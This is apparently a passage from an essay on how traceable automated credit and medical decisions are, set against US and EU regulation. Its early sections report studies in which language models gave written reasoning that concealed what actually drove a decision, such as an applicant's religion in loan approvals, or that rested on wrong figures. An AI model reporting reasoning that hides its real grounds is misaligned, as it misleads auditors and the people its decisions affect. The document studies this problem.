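Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. It can look like MYCIN's explanations, but MYCIN printed the rules it had run, whereas a chain of thought is more generated text. In 2025, Anthropic's researchers studied the internal computations of the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) reports that they found cases in which the model was given an answer and produced plausible reasoning for it that didn't match the computation behind its response.

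In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) looked for the same problem in decisions about loans, job interviews and university admissions. They made pairs of applications that differed in one attribute and gave them to seven models. They counted an attribute as a hidden influence if it shifted decisions in one direction by more than chance could explain and the models' reasoning cited it in no more than 30% of the cases where the decision changed.

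In one loan application, one sentence about the applicant's religion changed Claude Sonnet 4's decision. The finances were identical, but in one response the applicant's debt-to-income ratio was an insurmountable concern, and in the other good creditworthiness outweighed it. Neither response mentioned religion. Across 2,500 applications, the model approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and its reasoning cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed. Gemma 3 27B, a smaller model from Google, approved formally written applications 4.4 points more often, usually without citing tone as a reason.

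A single changed decision proves little, because the researchers collected only one response per version and the decision might have changed by chance. The evidence is the imbalance across thousands of pairs. A language model wrote the altered applications, and some probably differed in more than the intended attribute. A second model judged whether the reasoning cited the attribute. It agreed with human annotators 84% of the time and tended to mark citations where they found none, so it is more likely to have missed hidden influences than to have reported false ones. The models also varied a lot. Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned one race-related attribute in 67.5% of its ordinary responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1.

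Those models date from 2025, but newer ones show a similar pattern. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (2026) gave 15 models hints about which option someone preferred and measured how often their reasoning stated a decision to act on that preference. All 15 stated it less often when the hint was implicit, and also when it came from a tool's output rather than the user's message. This is a problem for auditing because a loan agent's reasoning is least likely to mention a broker's hint about an applicant when the hint is implicit and appears in a file the agent opens.

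Written reasoning still has some value as evidence. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* also describes research in which answers depended more on the written steps when problems were harder and when developers had trained the models specifically to reason. But a reviewer can't tell from the text alone whether a passage is reliable. Making the model repeatable wouldn't help, since it would produce the same passage each time.

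### Obeying rules without explaining how

A model can also follow explicit rules without leaving a usable account of them. In *LIVEMACE*, Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2026) had five language models trade with simulated money at live market prices for about 30 days in April and May 2026. Every four hours, each model could buy or sell, subject to hard limits, such as a ban on orders above 20% of the account, and softer preferences, such as keeping 5–15% in cash. The instructions required each model to list every rule it had checked and explain how it resolved conflicts.

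An ordinary program scored whether the trades followed the rules. Its score was the share of rounds that met all the hard limits, multiplied by the average satisfaction of the preferences. A language model then scored each trader's writing on whether it identified the right rules and handled conflicts in the right order of priority.

| Model | Followed the rules | Auditable rule reasoning |
|---|---|---|
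| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.872 | 0.882 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.847 | 0.623 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.751 | 0.775 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.634 | 0.677 |
| Qwen3-Max | 0.612 | 0.511 |

DeepSeek-V3.2 followed the rules nearly as well as Gemini, but its explanations were much worse. On May 2 it sold some small holdings, moved $500 out of one cryptocurrency and put $489 into bitcoin. The trades satisfied every rule and scored 1.0, but none of the model's 30 messages mentioned a rule, and its reasoning scored 0.1. The same happened in 14 of its 163 rounds. In other rounds it gave reasons but based them on wrong figures for its own holdings.

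The reasoning scores depend on the judge. When Zhao and colleagues used three language models as judges, DeepSeek's score ranged from 0.516 to 0.680, although the judges broadly agreed on the ranking and all put Qwen3-Max last. More importantly, the judges assessed only what the traders wrote. Gemini's score of 0.882 means that it usually cited the right rules and applied the right priorities. It doesn't show that those rules caused its trades, and the loan experiments are a reason to doubt that they always did. The program that checked the trades provides more dependable evidence. An auditor can use it to confirm that the bitcoin purchase was within the limits, but not to find out why the model bought bitcoin.

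### Comparing four kinds of system

Solozobov compares how much of six kinds of evidence different designs produce without extra tools: the decision's context, logic, thresholds, quality indicators, override records, and timing. Rule-based systems produce five of the six, for a score of 0.83. They lack only tamper-evident timing, because a hash chain has to be added to the rules. Systems that combine rules with a learned model score 0.50, and a learned model with human oversight scores 0.17. Systems in which several language-model agents delegate work to one another score zero, because no single point contains the decision and the logs record the agents' actions but not what authorised the decision.

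Solozobov tested no systems. He assigned all 24 ratings himself by reasoning about each design, and he leaves empirical validation to future work. The order of the scores is fairly robust, but the gaps between them depend on how evidence is counted. If evidence that needs extra tools counts for half, the scores become 0.92, 0.75, 0.58 and 0.17, and the learned model looks much closer to the rules.

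One rating also depends on the difference between repeating a decision and tracing it. The learned model gets its only full mark, for logic, because the company can store the network's numbers and use them to reproduce the output. If the record of the logic had to be rules that a reviewer could read, the learned model would lose that mark and score zero too.

### What repeatability makes possible

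Kroll (2018), in *The Fallacy of Inscrutability*, argues that people expect too much of explanations and too little of engineering. He says that no system is wholly inscrutable, because someone built it for a purpose and decided it was good enough. A regulator can demand the reasons for that decision, including the requirements, the alternatives the designers rejected and the test results. For example, a credit model that relies on how well applicants dress should fail validation, even if clothes correlate with income. Kroll also warns that a system can produce a plausible explanation for a wrong answer, and that people tend to trust the explanation more because it came from a machine.

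Repeatability is part of his remedy. He regards it as a design choice and calls it malpractice to leave it out of a system that needs it. The Thinking Machines result supports him, since the company's engineers removed variation that many people had considered unavoidable. Repeatable systems are easier to test, because a failed test fails again when an engineer investigates it. It is also easier to see the effect of changing one input. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty ran every text alone twice before putting it in a batch, so that they could attribute any difference to the batch. Arcuschin and colleagues changed one attribute at a time and found influences that the written reasoning usually left out, without needing access to the models' internals.

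Kroll also relies on statistical audits such as ProPublica's, which found that COMPAS wrongly rated black arrestees as high risk nearly twice as often as white arrestees. The disparity follows mathematically when arrest rates differ between groups and a score must mean the same risk for everyone. Kroll's approach is more useful than a trace of each decision for judging how a system treats groups, or whether a company should use it at all.

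Repeatability is less useful to the nurse, whose problem is one wrong payroll figure. Kroll accepts that people should be able to review the inputs and outputs of individual decisions, and the nurse's lender can use repeatability to investigate by rerunning her application with an income of €3,000 to see whether the score rises enough. But if nobody suspects the income figure, the lender has to try changing every input without knowing the correct values. If the error involves two of the sixty inputs together, there are 1,770 pairs to try.

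Even if the search succeeds, it shows only that a higher income would have changed the result. Some learned models are simple enough for a reviewer to read directly, which would shorten the search. With most neural networks, the lender could correct the nurse's application, but there would still be no manager-approved rule for her to challenge as unfair.

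## What does financial regulation require to be traced?

In the United States, a lender that refuses an application must give the applicant its reasons or tell her she can ask for them. This applies whether the refusal came from a rule, a score or a loan officer. The duty comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which Congress passed in 1974 to stop lenders discriminating by sex or marital status and extended two years later to race, religion, age and other grounds. Regulation B sets out the details. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency mainly in charge of the regulation, publishes an official commentary on it.

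Under the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A reason that merely sounds plausible for the applicant doesn't meet this standard. The lender has to know what its own process took into account, and the commentary explains what this means for four kinds of process:

| How the lender decided | Reasons it must give |
|---|---|
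| Automatic-denial rule | The specific factor that triggered the rule |
| Scoring system | Factors that the system scored, leaving out no principal reason |
| A person's judgment | Factors in the applicant's record that the person reviewed |
| Scoring and judgment combined | Factors from the stage that the applicant failed |

To follow the rule in the last row, a bank needs a small trace that shows which stage led to a refusal. Suppose a bank scores every application and sends some to a loan officer. If the bank refuses an applicant on her score alone, the reasons it gives must come from the score. If she passes the scoring stage and the officer then refuses her, the reasons must come from what the officer reviewed, even if the score used the same factors. If her score falls in a grey band between passing and failing and the officer refuses her, the reasons must come from both stages. Without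 a record of where she failed, the bank can't tell which reasons it must give her.

A lender also can't pass the duty on to the company that sold it a credit score. The Fair Credit Reporting Act separately requires the lender to disclose the score it used and the key factors that lowered it, but according to the commentary, those factors don't count as the lender's own reasons for refusing. If the lender refused someone because her credit report showed unpaid debts, it has to say so.

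The required reasons contain much less than a full trace. A lender can write "length of residence" without saying that the applicant's residence was too short, and it doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against her. It must disclose a factor such as the age of her car even if she can't see how it relates to repaying a loan. The commentary also advises that more than four reasons are unlikely to help. If the nurse's lender were American, it could give her debt payments relative to her income as the reason. She would know to check her income, but the notice wouldn't have to include the recorded figure of €2,000, the 40% limit or any argument for that limit.

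### One applicant, two main reasons

If an automatic-denial rule rejects an applicant, that rule is the lender's reason, but if her score is too low, the lender still has to work out which factors were mainly responsible. For example, a scorecard might award points for how much of her available credit she uses, how long her credit history is, and how many lenders have recently checked her file. She gets 20, 10 and 15 points, and her total of 45 is below the pass mark.

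The commentary describes two methods for choosing the reasons. Both calculate the same quantity for each factor:

shortfall = average points of a comparison group − applicant's points

In the first method, the comparison group is the applicants whose totals were at or slightly above the pass mark, and in the second it is all applicants.

| Factor | Applicant | Average just above pass mark | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
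|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit use | 20 | 35 | 15 | 50 | **30** |
| Length of history | 10 | 30 | **20** | 35 | 25 |
| Recent inquiries | 15 | 20 | 5 | 30 | 15 |
| Total | 45 | 85 | 40 | 115 | 70 |

The main reason is length of credit history under the first method and credit use under the second. The commentary permits both methods. The applicant's points are the same either way, but the two reasons call for different responses. She may be able to pay down her credit cards in a few months, but she can only wait for her credit history to get longer.

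The methods disagree because the average applicant scores 15 points more on credit use than someone who barely passed, but only 5 points more on length of history. Neither comparison is wrong. Comparing her with people who barely passed shows what kept her from passing, while comparing her with the average applicant shows how she differs from the lender's usual applicants. I expect most refused applicants to care more about what kept them from passing, but the regulation doesn't require lenders to use that comparison.

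The disagreement in this example is fairly mild, since a lender that gives two reasons will name the same two under either method. On a scorecard with twenty factors, the methods could choose partly different sets of four reasons. The commentary also accepts any other method whose results are substantially similar to those of either one. Because the two can disagree, this gives a lender considerable latitude in choosing a method.

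Both methods also work only if each factor has its own points. A neural network doesn't assign points to factors, so the lender first has to choose an attribution method, such as Shapley values. The regulation doesn't forbid neural networks. But an auditor can check a scorecard's reasons by subtracting a few numbers, while to check a network's reasons, the auditor first has to accept the lender's choice of method.

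Relying on a language model's written reasoning is riskier. Loan experiments by Arcuschin and colleagues suggest that a lender that copied this reasoning into a notice could leave out a principal reason, even an illegal one such as religion.

An automatic-denial rule leaves the lender no choice of comparison group. If a lender refuses everyone whose credit history is shorter than two years, it must disclose that factor when the rule triggers a denial. The order of the rules can still matter. If an applicant would fail two rules and the system stops at the first, the log will contain only one reason. She may fix that problem, apply again, and be refused under the second rule.

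### What changed in 2025 and 2026

The CFPB used to give lenders more specific advice about algorithms. In Circular 2022-03, it told them that using a complex algorithm didn't excuse them from giving specific and accurate reasons. In Circular 2023-03, it warned them against picking the nearest reason on a sample form if it wasn't the real one. The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*.

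The duty to give accurate reasons survived the withdrawal. NCLC (2025), the National Consumer Law Center, counts 67 documents that the CFPB withdrew that day and points out that the statutes, regulations and official commentaries stayed in force. The CFPB didn't criticise any particular document's content. It described the withdrawal as a pause for review and said it wouldn't prioritise enforcing the documents in the meantime. NCLC writes for consumers' lawyers, so its prediction that courts will still find the old circulars persuasive is partly advocacy. Its legal point is sound, because the circulars only interpreted a regulation that still requires accurate reasons. The practical loss may be larger than the legal one, since the CFPB also said it was cutting back enforcement and leaving much of the work to others.

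Two further rules amended Regulation B in 2026. One narrows an earlier rule on small-business lending data, according to KPMG's *CFPB Final Rules* (2026). The other took effect on 21 July and is more relevant here, although it leaves the comments on reasons for refusal in place. In *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), the CFPB concludes that the Act doesn't allow disparate-impact claims, in which an applicant challenges a policy that looks neutral but disproportionately harms a protected group without a legitimate rationale. The previous commentary had warned that neutral factors in credit scoring systems could face such challenges.

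Suppose rule 12 refuses part-time workers, most of whom are women, at twice the usual rate. A refused woman can still learn that her debt ratio was the reason. Previously, she could also have argued that the rule disproportionately affected women, and the lender might then have had to show why it needed a limit of 40%. On the CFPB's new reading, the Act no longer allows this argument, which was one of the few ways US credit law could require a lender to justify a rule.

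*CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*, a guide by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls it unclear whether courts will accept the CFPB's interpretation of the Act. The Supreme Court has never decided whether the Act covers disparate impact, and a 1976 Senate report said courts were free to consider the effects of a lender's practices. The CFPB responds that the Act lacks the language about effects found in other discrimination laws.

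### The procedure "actually applied"

In the EU, the right to an explanation comes from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a computer alone makes a decision that significantly affects them. Since the 2023 SCHUFA judgment, such a decision can include a credit score that a third party relies on heavily. The right applies whatever the technology, so it covers a refusal by a rule-based system as well as one by a neural network.

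The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) explained what the phrase means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company had refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman, called CK in the judgment, because an automated assessment by the credit-scoring company Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy. When CK asked for an explanation, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". It also gave her a score that indicated very good credit.

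CK therefore had an explanation, but apparently it didn't describe the assessment that had lost her the contract. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that Dun & Bradstreet hadn't explained enough. The company added nothing, Vienna's city authorities declined to enforce the ruling, and CK went to court again. The Vienna court appointed an expert, who thought CK needed at least her own data, the formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted the company to supply a list of scores it had calculated by the same rule over the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check this information.

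The CJEU instead held that CK was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data, in a concise and intelligible form. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step isn't enough, because most people couldn't understand it. Complexity also doesn't excuse a company from explaining its system. If the real assessment differed from the one Dun & Bradstreet had described to CK, the company had to explain the difference.

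This means a raw trace wouldn't satisfy the GDPR by itself. A log of 300 rule firings may contain everything an auditor needs and still be useless to the applicant. But a lender can write the explanation from the trace. In the nurse's case, the lender could say that it refused her because her debt payments were 45% of her recorded income and its limit is 40%, and that she would have passed with a monthly income of €2,250. Each of these figures comes from the trace or follows from it by simple arithmetic.

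The last part of that explanation matches a suggestion by the court, which said that for credit profiles, a national court could find it sufficient to tell someone how much a change in her data would have changed the result. A lender with a repeatable neural network can do this too, so the judgment doesn't force lenders to use rules.

I think this suggestion fits a little awkwardly with the requirement to explain the procedure "actually applied". The applicant learns that €2,600 would have been enough, which is true of the model, but not how the model combined her income with the other 59 inputs. There may also be many changes that would have been enough, and the lender chooses which to mention. With a single rule, the threshold is the procedure, so stating it satisfies both the suggestion and the requirement.

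The CJEU noted that a person's right to check her data comes from another part of the same article, which entitles her to the data itself. The nurse could use this right to discover the false €2,000 figure in her file. Together, the two rights give her most of what she could learn from a trace, whereas Regulation B entitles her only to the name of the factor.

Companies often object that an explanation would reveal trade secrets. Austrian law generally denied people access to their data in such cases, but the CJEU held that the GDPR doesn't allow a blanket exclusion. The company must instead give the disputed information to the regulator or a court, which decides how much the person may see. The company therefore needs a full record for that review as well as a short explanation for the customer. The review is also the best chance of catching a misleading explanation, because CK could hardly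 have shown from the explanation alone that Dun & Bradstreet had done something other than what it described.

### Logging and explanation under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act adds two duties for systems it classifies as high-risk, including those that assess people's creditworthiness. Article 12 requires that such a system be able to log events automatically throughout its lifetime, to help people identify risks and monitor how the system operates. The log doesn't have to give a reason for each decision, so a lender that recorded the date, the model version and a score of 0.31 might well comply.

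Under Article 86, as Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86* summarises it, a person affected by a decision can ask the organisation that used the system, such as a bank, for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the decision's main elements. The bank relies on the developer's instructions for the information it needs to answer. Unlike the GDPR right, this one doesn't require that a computer made the decision alone, so it can help someone whose loan officer made the final decision after looking at a score.

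Neither article helps a refused applicant much yet. In July 2026 the EU postponed many of the Act's requirements, mainly because the technical standards and official guidelines weren't ready. Article 12 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the category of high-risk systems that includes credit scoring, according to the amended text reproduced in Holistic AI's *Article 113*. Cobalt's *Digital Omnibus on AI* confirms this date. For AI in products such as machinery, the date is 2 August 2028.

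Article 86 isn't in the postponed part of the Act, so it has formally applied since 2 August 2026. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the EU postponed the provisions that classify a system as high-risk. The most natural reading is that an applicant can't use Article 86 against a bank until December 2027, though a court could conceivably read it differently.

The Act may also never apply to simple rules. According to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, the Act defines an AI system as one that "infers" from its input how to generate an output. The Act's introductory text excludes systems that only execute rules written by people, although it includes some systems that reason from encoded knowledge. The definition might cover a program like MYCIN, but it probably doesn't cover rule 12. If it doesn't, the nurse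 would have to rely on the GDPR.

### What US guidance on models leaves out

Explaining individual refusals doesn't show whether a lender's model works well. In the United States, bank supervisors address this through guidance on model risk, the risk of losses from decisions based on a model's output. On 17 April 2026, the three main federal bank regulators replaced their 2011 guidance with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2.

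The guidance recommends that banks assess a model's design and assumptions, compare its outputs with what happened, and keep monitoring it as conditions change. It also recommends "effective challenge", which means criticism by independent experts with enough standing to get the model changed. For a credit model, these experts might compare predicted defaults with actual ones and ask whether the training data still resembles the bank's customers. None of this requires a trace of any single decision. The guidance's two sentences on documentation describe how it can help but don't list what a bank should record.

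SR 26-2 is also a fairly weak obligation. It is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and a bank that ignores it won't face supervisory criticism for that alone. Regulators can still act if poor management of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

The guidance defines a model as a complex quantitative method that uses statistical, economic or financial theories to turn data into estimates. This definition and a footnote exclude two kinds of system that are important for traceability. One is generative AI, such as language models, and agents, which the regulators call "novel and rapidly evolving". The other is deterministic rule-based processes with no such theory behind their design or use.

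There is a good reason to exclude many rules. A rule that rejects unsigned forms makes no prediction, so there is nothing to compare with later defaults. But the exclusion has an odd effect on rules like the nurse's. If the credit manager worked out the 40% limit from data on defaults, then a statistical theory underpins the rule, and the bank might have to treat it as part of a model. If he copied the limit from the mortgage department, there may be no theory behind it at all, and the guidance wouldn't apply. The rule with the weaker justification is the one more likely to escape validation. (A single threshold may be too simple to count as a "complex" method in either case.)

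Regulation B doesn't fill this gap, because a lender can comply by naming the debt ratio as the reason. The rule might therefore be traceable in every case without any federal guidance addressing whether 40% is a sensible limit. The same gap can affect the fixed rules that banks use to detect money laundering, which can fail for a long time before anyone notices.

Both exclusions can also apply to a single decision. Suppose a bank uses a language model to read payslips and pass the applicant's monthly income to rule 12. If the model misreads €3,000 as €2,000, the rule wrongly refuses the applicant. SR 26-2 covers neither component, because the language model is generative and no theory underpins the rule. The guidance mostly covers conventional learned models, which fall between rules and agents in Solozobov's ratings.

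The regulators expect each bank to use its ordinary risk management to determine suitable controls for systems that SR 26-2 doesn't cover. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, also announced in *Model Risk Management* (2026) that the agencies would ask for information about banks' use of AI. The same bulletin rescinded the OCC's 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models.

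Supervisors have since begun looking at AI anyway. In June, PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026) relayed a Reuters report that regulators were asking banks about AI during routine examinations. Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026) reported that in September the umbrella group for state regulators, whose members supervise about 79% of US banks, published questions, document lists and risk tiers for examiners.

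The most detailed federal response came in November, when OCC (2026) gave its examiners a framework for banks' use of "super intelligence", the US government's current term for AI. It covers credit decisions, applies mainly to generative AI and agents, and includes documentation and auditability among its sixteen components. The framework also suggests classifying systems by the harm they could do, how much authority they have and how closely people oversee them. By these criteria, a simple rules-based agent that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff draft internal documents.

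This is a better test than whether a theory underpins the system, because a bad rule does the same harm to a refused applicant as a bad model. But the framework is for examiners, and Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) notes that it doesn't set supervisory expectations for banks. An examiner could use it to ask why a payslip-reading system refuses people at 40%, but it doesn't require the bank to have an answer.

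## What does medical regulation require to be traced?

A US lender must give an applicant its reasons after refusing credit. An important US test for medical software applies earlier, before a clinician acts on the software's advice. If the clinician can review the basis for that advice, the software may fall outside regulation as a medical device.

The test comes from the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, explains how it reads the test in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance dated 29 January that replaced a version from 6 January. The guidance isn't binding, and developers can satisfy the Act in other ways. Software for clinicians escapes the device rules only if it meets all four of these criteria:

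1. It doesn't process medical images, or signals and patterns from equipment such as a heart monitor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as test results or clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health care professional's decisions with recommendations and doesn't replace or direct her judgment.
4. It enables her to "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that she doesn't rely primarily on them.

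In the digoxin example, software that works out a potassium level from a laboratory instrument's electrical signal is a device, but the resulting number in the patient's chart is ordinary medical information. The FDA lists software that flags low potassium when a doctor prescribes digoxin among the functions that can fall outside regulation. Rule R2 might not, because it holds the order instead of warning the prescriber. As a concession on the third criterion, the FDA doesn't intend to enforce the device rules against software that recommends a single option, if that option is the only clinically appropriate one and the software meets the other criteria.

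### What the clinician should be able to see

To meet the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that the software or its labeling give the clinician:

- the software's purpose, its intended users and the patients it is for;
- the inputs it needs, how to obtain them, why they are relevant and what quality they must have;
- a plain-language account of the method, the data behind it and the results of validation studies;
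- relevant facts about the particular patient, including missing, corrupted or unexpected values.

Under the last item, the software in the digoxin example should show the clinician that a potassium result is missing, even if it uses an assumed value.

The FDA also thinks clinicians benefit from seeing how the software applied its logic to a particular patient, for instance by matching the patient's data to the criteria in a guideline. This comes close to a trace, but the guidance doesn't require one. The FDA lists statistical modeling and machine learning among the methods a developer might describe, and it accepts a comparison with a reference database as another way to show the logic.

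Two of the FDA's examples meet its requirements in different ways. One program lists treatments for kidney failure, describes how the patient's data match the guideline's criteria, and notes any expected input that was missing. The other suggests follow-up for patients with chronic lung disease based on their age and average daily steps. It does this by comparing each patient with similar people in a database, without needing to apply a guideline rule, and it warns the clinician if step counts are missing for some days.

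A program that suggests follow-up after a mammogram does not meet the requirement, even though its developer trained it on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites, because the clinician can't tell which information it took from the record, whether the developer tested it on independent data, or which variables most influenced the recommendation. Another program ranks treatments for depression using published studies. It discloses its inputs but still does not meet the requirement, partly because the clinician can't read the full studies or see which of them best match her patient.

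The guidance doesn't specify how to identify influential variables, so a developer might use Shapley values, despite the problems they have with credit scores. A clinician could then receive a post-hoc explanation, whereas a guideline-based program would have shown her the rule it applied.

### Why urgent decisions fail the test

The FDA doesn't consider software for critical, time-sensitive decisions to meet the fourth criterion, because clinicians are unlikely to have time to review the basis of a recommendation. It adds that urgency worsens automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on automated suggestions.

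This applies however simple the software is. Suppose a sepsis alarm runs one rule that tests a patient's temperature, heart rate and blood pressure. An investigator could check the rule's trace in a minute the next day, but the nurse has to respond to the alarm immediately. The FDA treats sepsis alarms as devices, even if their rules are traceable, both because they support urgent decisions and because they give a specific diagnostic output. They therefore come under the device rules, which can require FDA clearance or approval before they go on the market.

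The FDA used to discuss urgency under the third criterion. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) explains that the 6 January version of the guidance moved it to the fourth. National Law Review noticed that some of the old wording remained, and the 29 January version deleted a leftover reference to time-critical decisions. The practical approach barely changed, and Covington notes that the FDA still hasn't said when a decision counts as time-critical.

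The examples only partly settle this. A program that predicts a heart attack or similar event in the next 24 hours is a device. The FDA doesn't intend to enforce the device rules against one that predicts such events over a longer period from blood pressure, smoking and a few other facts. But it also describes predicting hospitalisation for heart failure from daily measurements as time-critical, without giving a time limit, so a developer whose program predicts events a week ahead would have to guess how the FDA would treat it.

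### Checking a rule and checking a score

Suppose a doctor has time to read during a routine appointment with a patient who takes digoxin. One program shows her that the patient's potassium was 3.3 mmol/L on Monday, that the hospital's guideline recommends a review below 3.5, and that no recent kidney test is on file. She can check whether the sample came from this patient, whether Monday's result is still current, and whether the guideline covers someone like him. She can also order the missing kidney test or disagree with the limit.

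Another program tells her only that the patient is at high risk of digoxin poisoning within a year. Its documentation lists the inputs and reports that, in a validation study, it flagged 80% of the patients who were later poisoned and 10% of those who weren't. If 5% of patients like hers are poisoned, the arithmetic for 1,000 of them is:

| | Poisoned | Not poisoned | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 95 | 135 |
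| Not flagged | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

About 30% of the flagged patients (40 of 135) will be poisoned. That figure is useful, and the doctor can also ask whether the study included patients like hers. But she can't tell whether her patient is one of the 40 who will be poisoned or one of the 95 who won't. Like the nurse with the sixty inputs, she also can't tell which input to check first.

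With the guideline message, the doctor can verify every step and still not know how often a potassium level of 3.3 leads to harm, or whether a review prevents it. She needs studies of the guideline to learn that, which is why the FDA recommends describing validation for rules as well as for learned models. A program could show her both the steps and the study results, but it can meet the fourth criterion without using a rule.

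### Labels for decision support in health records

Hospitals get much of their decision support through electronic health record software. The federal Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) sets the standards for certifying this software, and hospitals need certified software to take part in some Medicare programs. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), certified software with a predictive tool has had to make 31 "source attributes" available since January 2025. These include the tool's developer and funding source, its training data, its performance and its known risks.

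Rule-based tools had a shorter label. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) lists a citation for the recommendation, the developer, the source of funding, and the release and revision dates. These details would help a reviewer find the author of a rule like R1 and the evidence for its limit. But they aren't a trace, because they don't record what the tool did for a particular patient.

ONC is abolishing these requirements. Its HTI-5 rule, finalised in October 2026, removes the source attributes and developers' duty to manage the risks of predictive tools. The rule takes effect on 28 December, according to GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*.

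In December 2024, ONC's *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024) encouraged clinicians to tell their managers and software developers, "show me the source attributes!" A year later the office, by then called ASTP/ONC, proposed dropping them. It wrote that it had no public evidence that "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" had looked at one (ASTP/ONC, 2025). Developers had reported that most clinicians lacked the time or technical background to use the information during care. The office had also predicted that more transparency would save up to $3 billion over ten years by helping hospitals choose better sepsis models, but it found no evidence of this.

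This evidence is fairly weak. The labels had existed for less than a year, and a hospital committee that reads one before buying a tool has no reason to announce it. Nonalgorithmic reports that a large majority of public comments opposed the removal, and that some said the labels' real readers were governance, purchasing and safety teams at hospitals. Those teams can still demand the same information in their contracts, but a small hospital may have little bargaining power.

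ONC concluded that clinicians mostly don't read about a tool's data and validation, yet the FDA lets software avoid device regulation partly because clinicians can read such information. The two positions are legally compatible, since the fourth criterion concerns what the software enables clinicians to do, not what they actually do. But if ONC is right, meeting the criterion provides less protection than it seems to. The developer is also usually the first to judge whether its own software meets the criterion.

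The original HTI-5 proposal would have removed the certification criteria for tamper-resistant logs and audit reports. Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) counts 34 criteria that the office proposed to eliminate. The final rule eliminates 14, and Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, reports that it keeps the basic privacy and security requirements, the group that includes the logging criteria. Certified software should therefore still record who did what in a patient's chart, which helps establish who overrode an alert but not why the alert appeared.

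### Reasons for refusing to pay

Insurers often require prior authorization, meaning that a doctor must get a treatment approved before the insurer will pay for it. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, allows three responses from insurers covered by its 2024 rule. According to CMS's *Prior Authorization API*, they can approve the request and state when the approval ends, ask for more information, or deny the request and give "a specific reason".

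The duty to give a reason began in 2026 and applies to private Medicare plans, Medicaid and children's insurance programs, and plans on the federal insurance exchanges. It doesn't yet cover drugs, but in April 2026 CMS proposed extending it to them from 1 October 2027, as Becker's *CMS proposes extension of prior authorization rule to cover drugs* reports.

CMS didn't define "specific reason" for a denial. A summary by the law firm Manatt, reposted in inf2f's *From the article CMS Final Rule Requires Payers to Modify Prior Authorization* (2024), quotes CMS's suggestion that the reason could refer to the plan provisions behind the denial or cite the coverage criteria. An insurer can do this whether a rule, a learned model or a doctor produced the denial.

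For example, an insurer might refuse to pay for a spinal scan because its policy requires six weeks of physical therapy first. If it cites that policy, the patient knows what to dispute. Suppose he has had eight weeks of therapy, but the insurer's file shows only four because one clinic never sent its notes. As with the American lender's notice, the citation alone doesn't tell him what is in the file.

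Traditional Medicare is also adding reasons to its data. CMS's *Send 'Reason for Denial' Value in Prior Authorization Data* (2026) instructs its systems to send a reason code to a central database when a reviewer doesn't approve a prior authorization request. Analysts could use the codes to find reasons that are unusually common in one state. The codes are much less useful for checking a single case because they don't include the facts of that case.

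Some states regulate the software itself. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, forbids health insurers' AI tools from basing a decision solely on data about groups of patients. It allows only licensed professionals to issue denials on medical grounds and lets state regulators inspect the tools. To check whether a tool considered a patient's own history, an inspector will still need a record of the inputs in that patient's case.

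Records of human decisions can also reveal how a tool behaves. In WISeR, a Medicare pilot in six states, companies use AI to help assess prior authorization requests, and Medicare pays them partly from the savings on denials. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, obtained records of the pilot through a lawsuit. According to Nonalgorithmic, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) had sent compliance demands to four of the six companies over problems such as late decisions and apparently inaccurate denials.

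In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and the figure rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed the rest. The clinicians therefore approved 58% of the requests that the AI hadn't (22 of every 38). That 58% isn't an error rate, because a tool might be set to pass any unclear case to a person. Without records of both stages, nobody outside the pilot could have known how much the review changed the results.

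### Three readers of a trace

A clinician, a patient and an investigator may all need to examine the same decision, but at different times and for different purposes.

The clinician reads before acting and may have less than a minute. For the digoxin warning, she needs the potassium value, its date, the limit and anything missing. The FDA recommends putting the most relevant information first and keeping further detail available.

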